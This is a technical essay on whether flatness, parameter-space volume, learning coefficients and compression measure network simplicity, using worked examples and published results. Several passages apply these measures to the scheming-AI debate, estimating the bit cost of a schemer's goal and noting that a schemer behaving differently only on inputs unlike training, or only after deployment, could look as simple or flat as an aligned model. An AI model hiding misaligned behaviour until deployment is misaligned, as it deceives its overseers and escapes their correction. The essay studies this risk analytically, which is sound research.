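The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights and computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. We fit it to one point, x = 1 with target 1, using squared error. For positive w₁ the error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its second derivatives are 2w₂² with respect to w₁ and 2w₁² with respect to w₂. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the point exactly and compute the same function, which is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

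| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Second derivative for w₁ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Second derivative for w₂ | 2 | 200 |
| Trace | 4 | 200.02 |

If we add 0.01 to w₂, the first network outputs 1.01 and has an error of 0.0001. The second outputs 1.1 and has an error of 0.01, a hundred times larger.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's message length doesn't change in this example. In the second setting, w₁ has ten times the tolerance and w₂ a tenth, so w₂ needs as many extra bits as w₁ saves. The two cancel only because the unit has one weight on each side. If the unit had ten incoming weights, we could multiply them all by 10 and divide the one outgoing weight by 10. Each incoming weight would then take 3.3 fewer bits and the outgoing weight 3.3 more, so the message would shrink by about 30 bits while the function stayed the same. Doing this to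 two units would save about 60 bits, more than the 50 that Carlsmith allows for the advantage of a schemer's goal.

### Every good solution has a sharp twin

The example works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the next layer by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, some weight has a positive second derivative, so a suitable α can make a ReLU network that predicts well on new data arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

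Counting the sharp directions instead of measuring the sharpest one doesn't avoid the problem. In a deeper network, rescaling can make all the curved directions sharp at once, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-error region fails in the opposite way, because that volume is infinite for every minimum with non-zero layers, as Dinh and colleagues prove. If we tolerate an error of 0.01 in the two-weight network, w₁w₂ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the acceptable values of w₂ form a strip of height 0.2/w₁. The strip's area is about 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, another 0.46 between 10 and 100, and so on without end. To get a finite volume, we have to weight the parameter space by a distribution, such as the one the starting weights are drawn from.

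This argument leaves open whether training ever stops at the sharp twin. Dinh and colleagues accept that the well-generalising minima that standard training finds tend to be flatter than the others. Training might also avoid the twin because, as Miyagawa (2026) recalls in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gradient descent with step size η is stable near a minimum only if η · λ_max is at most 2. The two-weight network has no curvature along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so λ_max equals the trace. The limit on η is 0.5 at (1, 1) and about 0.01 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first setting but moves away from the second.

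Raw sharpness can affect where training ends up even though it isn't a property of the function. It is therefore better suited to explaining why training reached one parameter setting than to showing that one function is simpler than another.

### What each symmetry changes

A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves every output the same, such as rescaling a unit or swapping two hidden units. Rescaling also works for some activations other than ReLU. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the rule for any activation that multiplies its output by c^p when its input is multiplied by c. The incoming weights are multiplied by c, and the outgoing weight is divided by c^p. For a unit that squares its input, p is 2.

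Transformers have a much larger family of symmetries. An attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how strongly one position attends to another, but only their product affects the result. We can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix A and adjust the key matrix to cancel A, which leaves the product unchanged. The same is true of the head's other two matrices. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) counts 4d² parameters in a layer with four d × d matrices, of which these symmetries make 2d² redundant. For d = 512, that is about half a million redundant parameters in one layer. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* builds on a companion paper that completely describes the symmetries within attention heads.

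The last column below is about a small region around one setting, and asks whether the symmetry stretches it.

| Symmetry | Weight norm | Flatness (trace) | Volume near the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two hidden units | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescale a ReLU unit | Changes | Changes | Changes, unless the unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights |
| Scale the weights before a normalization layer, which cancels the overall scale | Changes | Changes | Changes |
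| Add one number to all the biases before a softmax, which depends only on differences | Changes | Same | Same |
| Insert A and its inverse between query and key | Changes, unless A is a rotation | Changes, unless A is a rotation | Same, because the two matrices have equal size |

Unlike the flatness around one setting, the total volume of all the settings that compute a function doesn't change when you move from one equivalent setting to another, because it already includes them all.

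### Changing the coordinates

The symmetries above all move the network to another point in the same parameter space. Reparameterization instead leaves the network where it is and describes it with different numbers. Dinh and colleagues treat this as a separate objection, which applies to volume as well as flatness.

Suppose the error depends on one weight w and has two minima with the same curvature, at w = 1 and w = 8. If the computer instead stores u, the cube root of w, the minima are at u = 1 and u = 2. This change multiplies the curvature by (3u²)², which is 9 at the first minimum and 144 at the second, so the second is now 16 times as curved as the first. The low-error interval around the second is a quarter as wide as the one around the first, so if we draw u uniformly, the first minimum has four times the volume.

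Volume has a simple remedy, which is to transform the distribution along with the coordinate. If w is uniform, then the density of u is proportional to 3u². That makes it four times higher at the second minimum, which exactly cancels the narrower interval. Sharpness has a similar remedy. According to da Silva and colleagues, Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it stays fixed if one also transforms the metric, the rule that gives the length of a step. (The learning coefficient needs no such care, since it doesn't change under smooth invertible changes of coordinates.)

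Weight normalization, a common training technique, changes the curvature just by writing each weight vector as a length times a direction. A reported volume or sharpness therefore means little unless its author states the coordinates and the distribution or metric.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness (2021) lets each weight move in proportion to its size. For small changes averaged over random directions, this replaces the trace with Σ hᵢwᵢ², where hᵢ is the second derivative for weight i. At (1, 1) the sum is 2 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 4. At (10, 0.1) it is 0.02 · 100 + 200 · 0.01, which is also 4. Petzka and colleagues' relative sharpness (2021) also stays the same when a layer or unit is rescaled.

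Adaptive sharpness can change under the attention symmetry. Suppose a network computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and has to output 1. Both a = b = (1, 0) and its rotation by 45 degrees, a = b = (0.707, 0.707), do this. The ordinary trace is 4 in both cases, but the adaptive sum falls from 4 to 2 after the rotation.

Da Silva and colleagues remove all such symmetries together by treating each set of equivalent settings as a single point and choosing a metric that the symmetries leave unchanged. Under this metric, adding 1 to w₁ at (10, 0.1) is as long a step as adding 0.1 at (1, 1). Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in error within a given distance along geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space. Ignoring the curvature reduces the measure to adaptive sharpness.

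Many metrics satisfy this condition, and da Silva and colleagues use two. In the two-weight network, the first divides a change in each weight by that weight, and the second multiplies it by the other weight. A cheaper repair is to search all the equivalent settings for the lowest ordinary trace. All three ignore rescaling, and they agree when the target is 1. When the target is 2, they don't:

| Way of computing the trace | Target 1 | Target 2 |
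|---|---|---|
| With the first metric (the adaptive sum) | 4 | 16 |
| Lowest ordinary trace over equivalent settings | 4 | 8 |
| With the second metric | 4 | 4 |

Depending on the choice of metric, the function with the larger output is four times as sharp as the other, twice as sharp, or equally sharp. Ignoring symmetries makes a measure a property of the function, but it doesn't determine which functions count as simple. The choice of metric plays the same role here as the choice of programming language does for description length.

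### Whether flatness predicts generalization

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on networks much larger than those in earlier studies. They compared every pair of networks using Kendall's rank correlation. A pair raises the score if the sharper network also has the higher test error, and lowers it otherwise. A score of 1 means sharpness ranks all the pairs correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

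- For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, sharpness didn't identify the best networks on ImageNet. On three sets of unusual images, the flatter networks did consistently worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, which means that sharpness ranked at most 52 percent of pairs correctly. On one of the tests the copies' errors ranged from 45 to 95 percent, so there was plenty to predict.

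These networks might have been too large or too far from a minimum, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image data set, and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness did track test error. Across all of them, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scale of the outputs. Without that normalisation it was −0.68 for the transformers, so the flatter network had the higher test error in 84 percent of pairs.

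Sharpness did track the learning rate η, the size of the training steps, with larger steps giving flatter networks. That fits the stability limit, which rules out sharp minima when η is large. Large steps help in some settings, but they can damage useful features when someone fine-tunes a network such as CLIP. A measure that mostly reflects step size will then favor the worse network.

The right measure also depends on the data. In a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by a product of two weights, one version of average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute products, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute product. A network with products (1, 0, 0, 0) has a lower average-case value than one with products (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), 1 against 2, but a higher worst-case value, 1 against 0.5. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true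 rule uses one input, and the worst-case measure is better if the rule uses all inputs equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a rule that ignores 90 percent of its inputs, and even the suitable measure reached a correlation of only about 0.8.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found the same dependence in two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and training methods that minimise sharpness sometimes avoid them and sometimes don't.

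Da Silva and colleagues reply that earlier tests on transformers used measures that didn't account for the attention symmetry. With geodesic sharpness, they report stronger correlations than any they had seen, for both image transformers and language models. This is good evidence that the symmetry had obscured a correlation, but not yet that flat solutions are better, because a strong rank correlation can be negative, as it was for the CIFAR-10 transformers.

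The most recent work I could weigh here is theoretical.

 Miyagawa defines flatness as the trace under a fixed metric, after removing the symmetries, and links it to generalization in three steps:

1. If SGD is stable near a solution with zero training error, the flatness there is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size. With batches of 5 and η = 0.1, the limit is 100.
2. The flatness, times a constant, limits how steeply the output changes around the training inputs, on average.
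3. If new inputs lie close enough to the training inputs, this smoothness limits the error on them.

Miyagawa checked the first step on a ten-unit network with 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of η and B, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 stayed within the limit. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether flatness predicts generalization. The theorem also assumes that SGD moves in the space without symmetries, whereas ordinary SGD updates the raw parameters.

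The second step gives some support to the argument that networks favour smooth functions and so disfavour schemers. But it limits the slope only at the training inputs, so a schemer that behaves differently only on inputs unlike any in training could be just as flat as an aligned model. Smoothness also depends on the choice of coordinates. Dinh and colleagues point out that rescaling the inputs before they enter the network changes the slope.

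### A check for any proposed measure

Anyone with a trained network can run these steps on a measure of simplicity:

1. Compute the measure several times to see how much the estimate varies, and save the network's outputs on a few hundred inputs.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias of one ReLU unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. In a transformer, multiply one head's query matrix by an invertible matrix A and its key matrix by the transpose of A's inverse. Use an A that mixes columns, since adaptive sharpness can pass when A only rescales them.
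3. Confirm that the outputs match the saved ones up to rounding, then compute the measure again. If it moved by more than the estimates vary, it describes the parameter setting. To compare functions, use the lowest value over equivalent settings or a measure that ignores the symmetry.
4. Double the weights of the final layer, which changes only the network's confidence. If the measure moves, compare only networks with equal loss, as with the norm, or normalise the outputs first.
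5. Rank two different networks, then rank them again after a change of coordinates, such as storing cube roots of the weights, and transform the distribution or metric to match. A ranking that flips reveals a hidden dependence on the coordinates.
6. Rank them once more with another metric that respects the same symmetries. If this ranking flips, the claim needs a reason for preferring one metric.
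7. To use the measure for prediction, train many networks on the same data and compute the rank correlation with the outcome of interest, both among networks with the same learning rate and across all of them. A correlation that appears only when the learning rate varies may reflect the step size and nothing about the solutions.

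## Measure the volume of parameter space

Unlike flatness, the volume of a function f includes every parameter setting that computes f. If the parameters are drawn from the distribution used to initialize the weights, this volume is the prior probability P(f). The quantity −log₂ P(f) expresses that probability in bits, so drawing a 10-bit function at random is as likely as tossing ten heads in a row with a fair coin.

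### What seven-bit functions cost

Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions in their samples by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to

P = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7r),

a curve with no constants fitted to the data. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, the commonest costs about 6.5 bits and the rarest about 134.5, whereas a learner without any bias would pay 128 bits for each. Only the cheap end of this range is a measurement, since ten billion draws can't show a function that costs much more than 33 bits.

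Volume fell as complexity rose on several measures: the Lempel-Ziv score, the length of a simplified Boolean expression, and two measures of how often the answer changes when a few input bits flip. The constant function is simple on all of these measures, but parity's complexity depends on the measure. A short program can compute parity, but its simplified Boolean expression is the longest possible. One of the sensitivity measures adds the share of one-bit flips that change the answer to the share of two-bit flips that do. Parity scores 1 + 0 and a random table scores about ½ + ½, so a preference for functions that are simple on this measure doesn't favor parity over a random table.

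The same is true of another candidate, entropy, which *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses to measure how unevenly a function's outputs are split between 0 and 1. If p is the share of inputs with output 1, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for parity, which outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs, and it is close to 1 for nearly every random truth table.

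Even if each simple function occupies a large volume, random networks may not usually compute something simple, because complex functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each function f has a probability P(f) proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found this nearly flat distribution in networks with ordinary starting weights. If the preference for simple functions were slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions at K = 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those at K = 20.

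This explains why widening the starting weights of the tanh networks did so much harm. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but that wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones. In a test that trained on 100 of the 128 inputs, 10,000 samples of the widened network contained no solution with complexity below about 70, while the ordinary network produced none above about 70.

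### A short program doesn't guarantee a large volume

The link between volume and program length comes from the coding theorem, which Levin proved in 1974. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, the probability P(x) that it prints x satisfies

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c)

for some constant c. The left-hand side holds because the shortest program for x is itself one of the things the random bits can spell out, and they do so with probability 2^−K(x).

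For maps that aren't universal machines, such as the parameter-function map, Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound in 2018 that keeps only the right-hand side:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b).

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, such as the Lempel-Ziv score, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. A program containing a description of the network could compute the volume of every function and give each one a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so a function with a large volume has a short description. The argument works only if the network's description is short compared with the functions and there are many more parameter settings than functions. K̃ must also be a reasonable approximation to K, which rules out maps that mostly produce pseudorandom outputs.

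For functions of seven input bits, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because the program that builds the network would be longer than the function's 128-bit truth table. The agreement in the experiments is therefore an empirical finding. The bound also does not prove that a map favours some outputs over others. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, it implies only that any strong bias will be towards simple outputs.

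The missing left-hand side matters more for arguments about particular functions. No setting of the weights has to implement the shortest program, so a function with a short program can have a tiny volume or zero volume. For example, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't compute the parity of even two bits. The sums for inputs 00 and 11 would have to be below the threshold and the sums for 01 and 10 above it, but the two pairs of sums have the same total.

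Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) give less extreme cases in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. Two symmetrical shapes into which short RNA molecules fold have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as probable because the other includes single bonds that are physically hard to form. In another case, a machine with a fixed number of internal states reads one string and writes another. It rarely writes a row of 0s followed by an equally long row of 1s, because it would have to count the 0s and can't store large counts.

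They also limit the combined probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the upper bound to about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 11, that is about one in a thousand. Randomly drawn networks will therefore nearly always compute functions whose probability is close to the bound, but a particular function chosen in advance may still be far below it.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, measured the difference this makes. They took pairs of outputs from four maps and guessed that the simpler output was more probable, choosing at random when the complexities were equal. They selected the pairs in two ways, by feeding the map random inputs and by sampling uniformly from the list of outputs.

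| Map | Correct guesses, random inputs | Correct guesses, even picks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with a fixed number of states | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Alaskandarani and Dingle consider the figures in the last column too high for every map except the first, because their samples missed many of the rarer outputs. None of these maps is a neural network, but networks show the same scatter below the bound. Two goals thought up by hand are more like an even pick than a random draw, so 63 percent is the more relevant figure for comparing them. They also point out that the problem doesn't fade as outputs get more complex, unlike the effect of the constant that comes from the choice of machine.

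The bound is also very general, applying to any learner with a simple map and far more parameter settings than functions, and to every network architecture in the same way. Ard Louis, who worked on the seven-bit experiments, writes in an article for the University of Oxford that the results are too broad to explain why some architectures do better than others on particular data.

### Does training sample by volume?

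Volume helps predict the result of training only if SGD finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. In that case, the probability of ending at a function f that fits the training set S is about P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit S.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit the training data. They estimated P(f)/P(S) for each function using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network, and compared the estimate with how often two variants of SGD found that function. They reported close agreement when the model's random weights had a spread of 10, but the correlation was significantly worse at a spread of 1.

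Mingard and colleagues predicted something coarser, the complexity of the learned function. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1−ε)^m of fitting m random examples, which is under 4 percent for ε = 5 percent and m = 64. They multiplied this chance by the probability that a random network has a given complexity. The product matched the main features of the results of 1,000 training runs, for three target functions and several training set sizes. They also report that *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, found agreement "to first order" between SGD and sampling by volume on many data sets and architectures.

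First-order agreement is impressive when probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but a discrepancy of a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits, hardly shows on that scale. A thousand runs are also too few to test the probability of a solution that SGD finds once in a million runs.

Some of the evidence against the claim comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues themselves. They measured the variance of trained weights and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed in their estimates. When they used the measured value, their bounds on the test error rose above 50 percent, so the bounds no longer guaranteed better results than guessing. They suggest that SGD may find flat solutions more often than volume predicts. That fits the stability limit on SGD, which keeps it away from sharp settings even though those settings count towards a function's volume.

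Grokking is also a problem for the claim that SGD samples by volume. If it did, the first solution to fit all the examples would already be a typical draw, and further training wouldn't systematically change it. Yet networks that grok switch from memorising to generalising long after they first fit the examples. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the training error first reached zero, so their results don't cover later training. They also expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training method adds. The evidence for the claim is therefore strongest for small networks that stop training early and weakest for the systems people usually apply it to.

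### How fast the volume shrinks

The outputs of most networks are real numbers, and two networks almost never match exactly. So we allow some error. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space in which the error is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the central quantity of singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Each time we halve ε, V(ε) falls by a factor of 2^λ, so the cost rises by λ bits.

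Take two parameters x and y, each between −1 and 1, so that the square has an area of 4.

- If the error is x² + y², the minimum is an isolated point. The region below ε is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so its share is πε/4 and λ = 1.
- If the error is x², every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum. The region is a strip of width 2√ε along this valley, its share is √ε, and λ = ½.
- If the error is x²y², two valleys cross. The share is √ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε)), so λ is still ½ but the volume is larger.

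| Error | Cost at ε = 0.0001 | Cost at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 13.6 bits | 20.3 bits |
| x² | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| x²y² | 4.2 bits | 7.0 bits |

With d parameters, an ordinary isolated minimum has λ = d/2, and each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers λ by ½. The two-weight network with target 1 has one such direction, along the valley w₁w₂ = 1. So λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace of the Hessian is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second.

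The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume shrinks with ε, and it leaves out the constant factor c. The errors x² and 100x² both give λ = ½, but at every ε the second has a tenth of the volume and takes 3.3 more bits to specify.

### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2021 comparison of SGD with sampling, has argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. He says the same function can have a high or a low learning coefficient depending on the architecture. He also constructs a learner that meets all the theory's assumptions but would still generalise badly, so the theorems don't guarantee good generalisation, although they seem to.

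A one-weight example (not Skalse's) shows how this can happen. Let R be a random table and S a function with a short program, and let the network's output be

R(x) + w³ · (S(x) − R(x)).

At w = 0 the network computes R, and at w = 1 it computes S. If R is the target, the error near w = 0 grows like w⁶, so λ is 1/6. If S is the target, the error near w = 1 grows like 9(w−1)², so λ is ½. At ε = 0.000001 the region around R is about 300 times as wide as the one around S. If we replace w³ with 1 − (1−w)³, the region around S becomes the wider one. Both networks can compute both functions, so the preference depends only on how the weight enters the formula.

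One objection is that Skalse ties generalisation too closely to Kolmogorov complexity. He answers that by generalisation he mostly means low test error, and he assumes that real problems tend to have short descriptions. This is an assumption about the world that no theorem can prove. He also expects fully connected networks to favour small Boolean circuits, or something close to that, more than short programs.

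Defenders of the theory also compare the size of this effect with that of a preference for short programs. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, a solution's weight is roughly proportional to n^−λ, where λ is its learning coefficient, while a preference for short programs written into the prior adds a fixed number of bits regardless of n. If two solutions fit the data equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 5, then after a million examples the one with the lower coefficient has an advantage of about 100 bits, twice the 50 that Carlsmith allows for a schemer's simpler goal.

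The reply is right about which solution is favored within a fixed architecture, but it doesn't answer Skalse's main point. The theory takes the architecture as given, so it doesn't explain why the architectures people use give low coefficients to the functions people want.

### Volume in place of program length

The main theorems of singular learning theory also assume that all examples come independently from one distribution, so they are hard to apply to a network that is trained on one kind of input and then used on another. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound without this assumption.

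The learner in the bound is Bayesian. It starts with a uniform distribution over a box of parameter settings, and it predicts each yes-or-no label by averaging over all of them, with more weight on those that have predicted well so far. Its loss on a label is log₂(1/the probability it gave to that label). The derivation has five steps:

1. Multiply the probabilities that the learner gave to N labels in a row. Because it updates by Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the whole box, of the probability that each setting gives to the full sequence.
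2. Pick any setting w*. Collect all the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input, and write their share of the box as 2^−C.
3. Each of these settings gives the full sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it.
4. Leave out the rest of the box, which can only lower the average. The learner's product is then at least 2^−C · 2^(−Nε) times the probability from w*.
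5. Take the negative logarithm:

loss(learner) ≤ C + Nε + loss(w*).

With C = 2,000 bits, a million labels and ε = 0.001, the learner's total loss is at most 3,000 bits higher than that of w*, or 0.003 bits per label. A larger ε lowers C but raises Nε, so the best choice of ε shrinks as N grows.

The standard bound for a learner that averages over programs has the same form, with the length of the shortest program in place of C. Bushnaq traces both terms to the same cause. If a program uses only the first ℓ of T random bits, the other T − ℓ can take any value, so the program fills a share 2^−ℓ of the space. In the same way, a function with many free parameters fills a large share of the box.

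C resembles −log₂ V(ε), but it requires agreement on every possible input, whereas V(ε) requires only a low average error on the training distribution. Because of this stricter condition, the bound still holds when the inputs change. The condition also leaves less volume, so C seems to be the larger of the two, at least when w* makes the correct predictions. Bushnaq expects C to be smaller.

The bound limits the learner's total loss but not when the loss occurs. If a rival function agrees with w* on every training input and differs in deployment, the learner loses nothing in training and can still lose up to the full C bits afterwards. When deployment begins, the learner's relative weight on the two functions depends only on their volumes. If the rival's volume is smaller by a factor of 2^10 (10 bits), the learner gives it about a thousandth of the weight it gives w*. If training samples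 by volume, the same ratio determines how likely it is to produce a schemer rather than an aligned model that behaves identically in training.

### Do parameters behave like programs?

If random parameters favoured the same functions as random programs, an argument about program length would carry over to networks. Bushnaq splits this idea into two conjectures, both for a universal machine with limits on time and memory:

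- **From networks to programs.** A learner that averages over programs does as well as any network setting w*, up to the volume cost C of w*, the length of a program that describes the architecture, and some rounding error.
- **From programs to networks.** A learner that averages over network parameters does as well as any program, up to the program's length, the cost of specifying the machine in the network's weights, and some rounding error.

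Bushnaq thinks something like the first is true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. The second is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many can't simulate a universal machine. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

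Recurrent networks and transformers that write out a chain of thought can simulate such a machine. Bushnaq at first expected that to be enough, but the proof had trouble with the parameters that the simulation doesn't use. These must not disturb the computation, whatever their values, and his constructions ensured this only with a factor above 1 in front of the program's length. If that factor is 1.5, a program of 1,000 bits counts as 1,500, and a 50-bit gap between two programs becomes 75. He leaves open whether a better construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property. Musat's partial results also count against a simple match, because small networks that encode short programs become vanishingly rare when weights are drawn independently.

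### Estimating volume in larger networks

Counting random networks works only for simple functions, which occupy a large volume. If a function appears k times in a sample, the estimate of its volume has a relative error of about 1/√k, so 100 appearances give the volume to within about 10 percent. Each extra bit of complexity halves the volume and so doubles the number of draws needed.

A Gaussian process can estimate volumes too small to measure by sampling random networks. If a network is very wide and its weights are random and independent, its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution that one can calculate from the architecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this to estimate P(S), the total volume of the functions that fit a training set. On ten images of handwritten digits, the estimate agreed extremely well with a count from 10 million random networks.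 With 1,000 inputs, two ways of approximating the final step gave logarithms that differed by up to about 10 percent, which is 100 bits for a volume of 2^-1000.

Their results also show what real data cost. They turned P(S) into a limit on the average test error with the formula

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where m is the number of examples and δ the permitted chance that the limit fails. For a convolutional network with 10,000 digit images in two classes, the limit was 13.4 percent and the actual error 2.3 percent. Working backwards, P(S) comes to roughly 2^−2,000, or 0.2 bits per label. For CIFAR-10 photographs the limit was 48.5 percent and the actual error 32 percent, which puts the cost near 9,500 bits. That is almost a full bit per label, so random networks barely favour the correct labels of the photographs over arbitrary ones.

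Neither method isolates the region around one trained network. A natural way to measure that region's volume is to start at the trained weights, pick random directions, and find the distance r in each at which the outputs change by more than a set tolerance. If every straight line from the trained weights leaves the region only once, the volume is that of a ball of radius 1 times the average of r^D, where D is the number of parameters. Because r is raised to the power D, a 1 percent error in r changes the base-2 logarithm of the volume by about 14,000 bits in a network with a million parameters.

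The average also depends on directions that a random search almost never tries. Suppose D is 1,000 and the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of the axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume is 2^3,322 times that of the unit ball. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about r = 1.41, which suggests a factor of only 2^500. Using a thousand directions instead of one would add only about 100 bits to the estimate. A better search favors the long axes, for instance by using the curvature of the error, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Comparing two solutions of the same network helps if both estimates are off by similar amounts, but a method that misses thousands of bits can't reliably measure a 50-bit difference between them.

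The learning coefficient is easier to estimate. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to SGD, so the parameters wander around the trained solution. They visit each setting with probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the error and β sets how strongly the walk favours low error. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the average error along the walk is λ/β above the minimum. In the two-parameter valley with β = 100, the average would be about 0.005 above the minimum, and multiplying that by β gives λ = ½. Bushnaq asks whether the same walk could estimate C and whether C also grows in proportion to log₂(1/ε), but nobody has settled this yet. Estimates of the learning coefficient can at least be checked against Urdshals and colleagues' compression experiments on the Pythia language models.

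## Compress the trained network

A more direct way to estimate how many bits a trained network needs is to shorten it until its predictions get noticeably worse. Engineers already do this to make large models cheaper to run. As a measurement, it takes four steps:

1. Choose a data set and a loss, and measure the trained network's loss on that data.
2. Set a tolerance ε, the largest rise in loss at which the shortened network still counts as the same solution.
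3. Choose a compression scheme, apply it more and more strongly, and measure the loss each time.
4. Record the strongest compression that keeps the rise within ε, and count the bits that the shortened network takes.

The common schemes shorten a network in different ways:

- Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With 16 values, a weight takes 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32.
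- Pruning sets some weights, or whole attention heads, to zero.
- Low-rank factorization replaces a matrix of weights with a product of thinner ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if only its 100 strongest directions matter, 200,100 numbers are enough.
- Subspace training goes back to the random starting weights and adjusts only k numbers, which move the network within a random k-dimensional slice of parameter space. The receiver can rebuild the slice from the random seed, so the sender transmits only the k numbers.

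Subspace training can need far fewer bits than the other methods. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculated from published results that a small image network needs only 290 such numbers to reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The size of the compressed file is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, as with any program for a function. A failure to compress doesn't show that no short description exists, because a cleverer scheme might succeed. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the example of a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples. Its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding them too coarsely changes the outputs. Even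 at one bit per weight, the file would take billions of bits. But a very short description exists, because anyone with the random seed could regenerate the starting weights and repeat the training on those few examples.

A lower bound requires knowing how the data arose. Suppose 50,000 images get random labels from ten classes. Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that, with probability above 99.9 percent, no code can transmit these labels in fewer than 166,085 bits, even to a receiver who has the images. A network that gets every label right must therefore hold about that much information, however anyone compresses it.

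The upper bound also depends on what the receiver already has, namely the architecture, the software that runs it and the decompression program. These play the same role as the programming language in Kolmogorov complexity, and the bound leaves out their length. This omission doesn't affect a comparison between two networks that share all three.

### Bits per weight and the learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues connected compression with the learning coefficient λ, the exponent that says how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks. They proved that, for n independent examples from a distribution that the network can express, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the best possible by

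λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The whole number m is 1 for an ordinary valley and 2 for crossing valleys like those of x²y².

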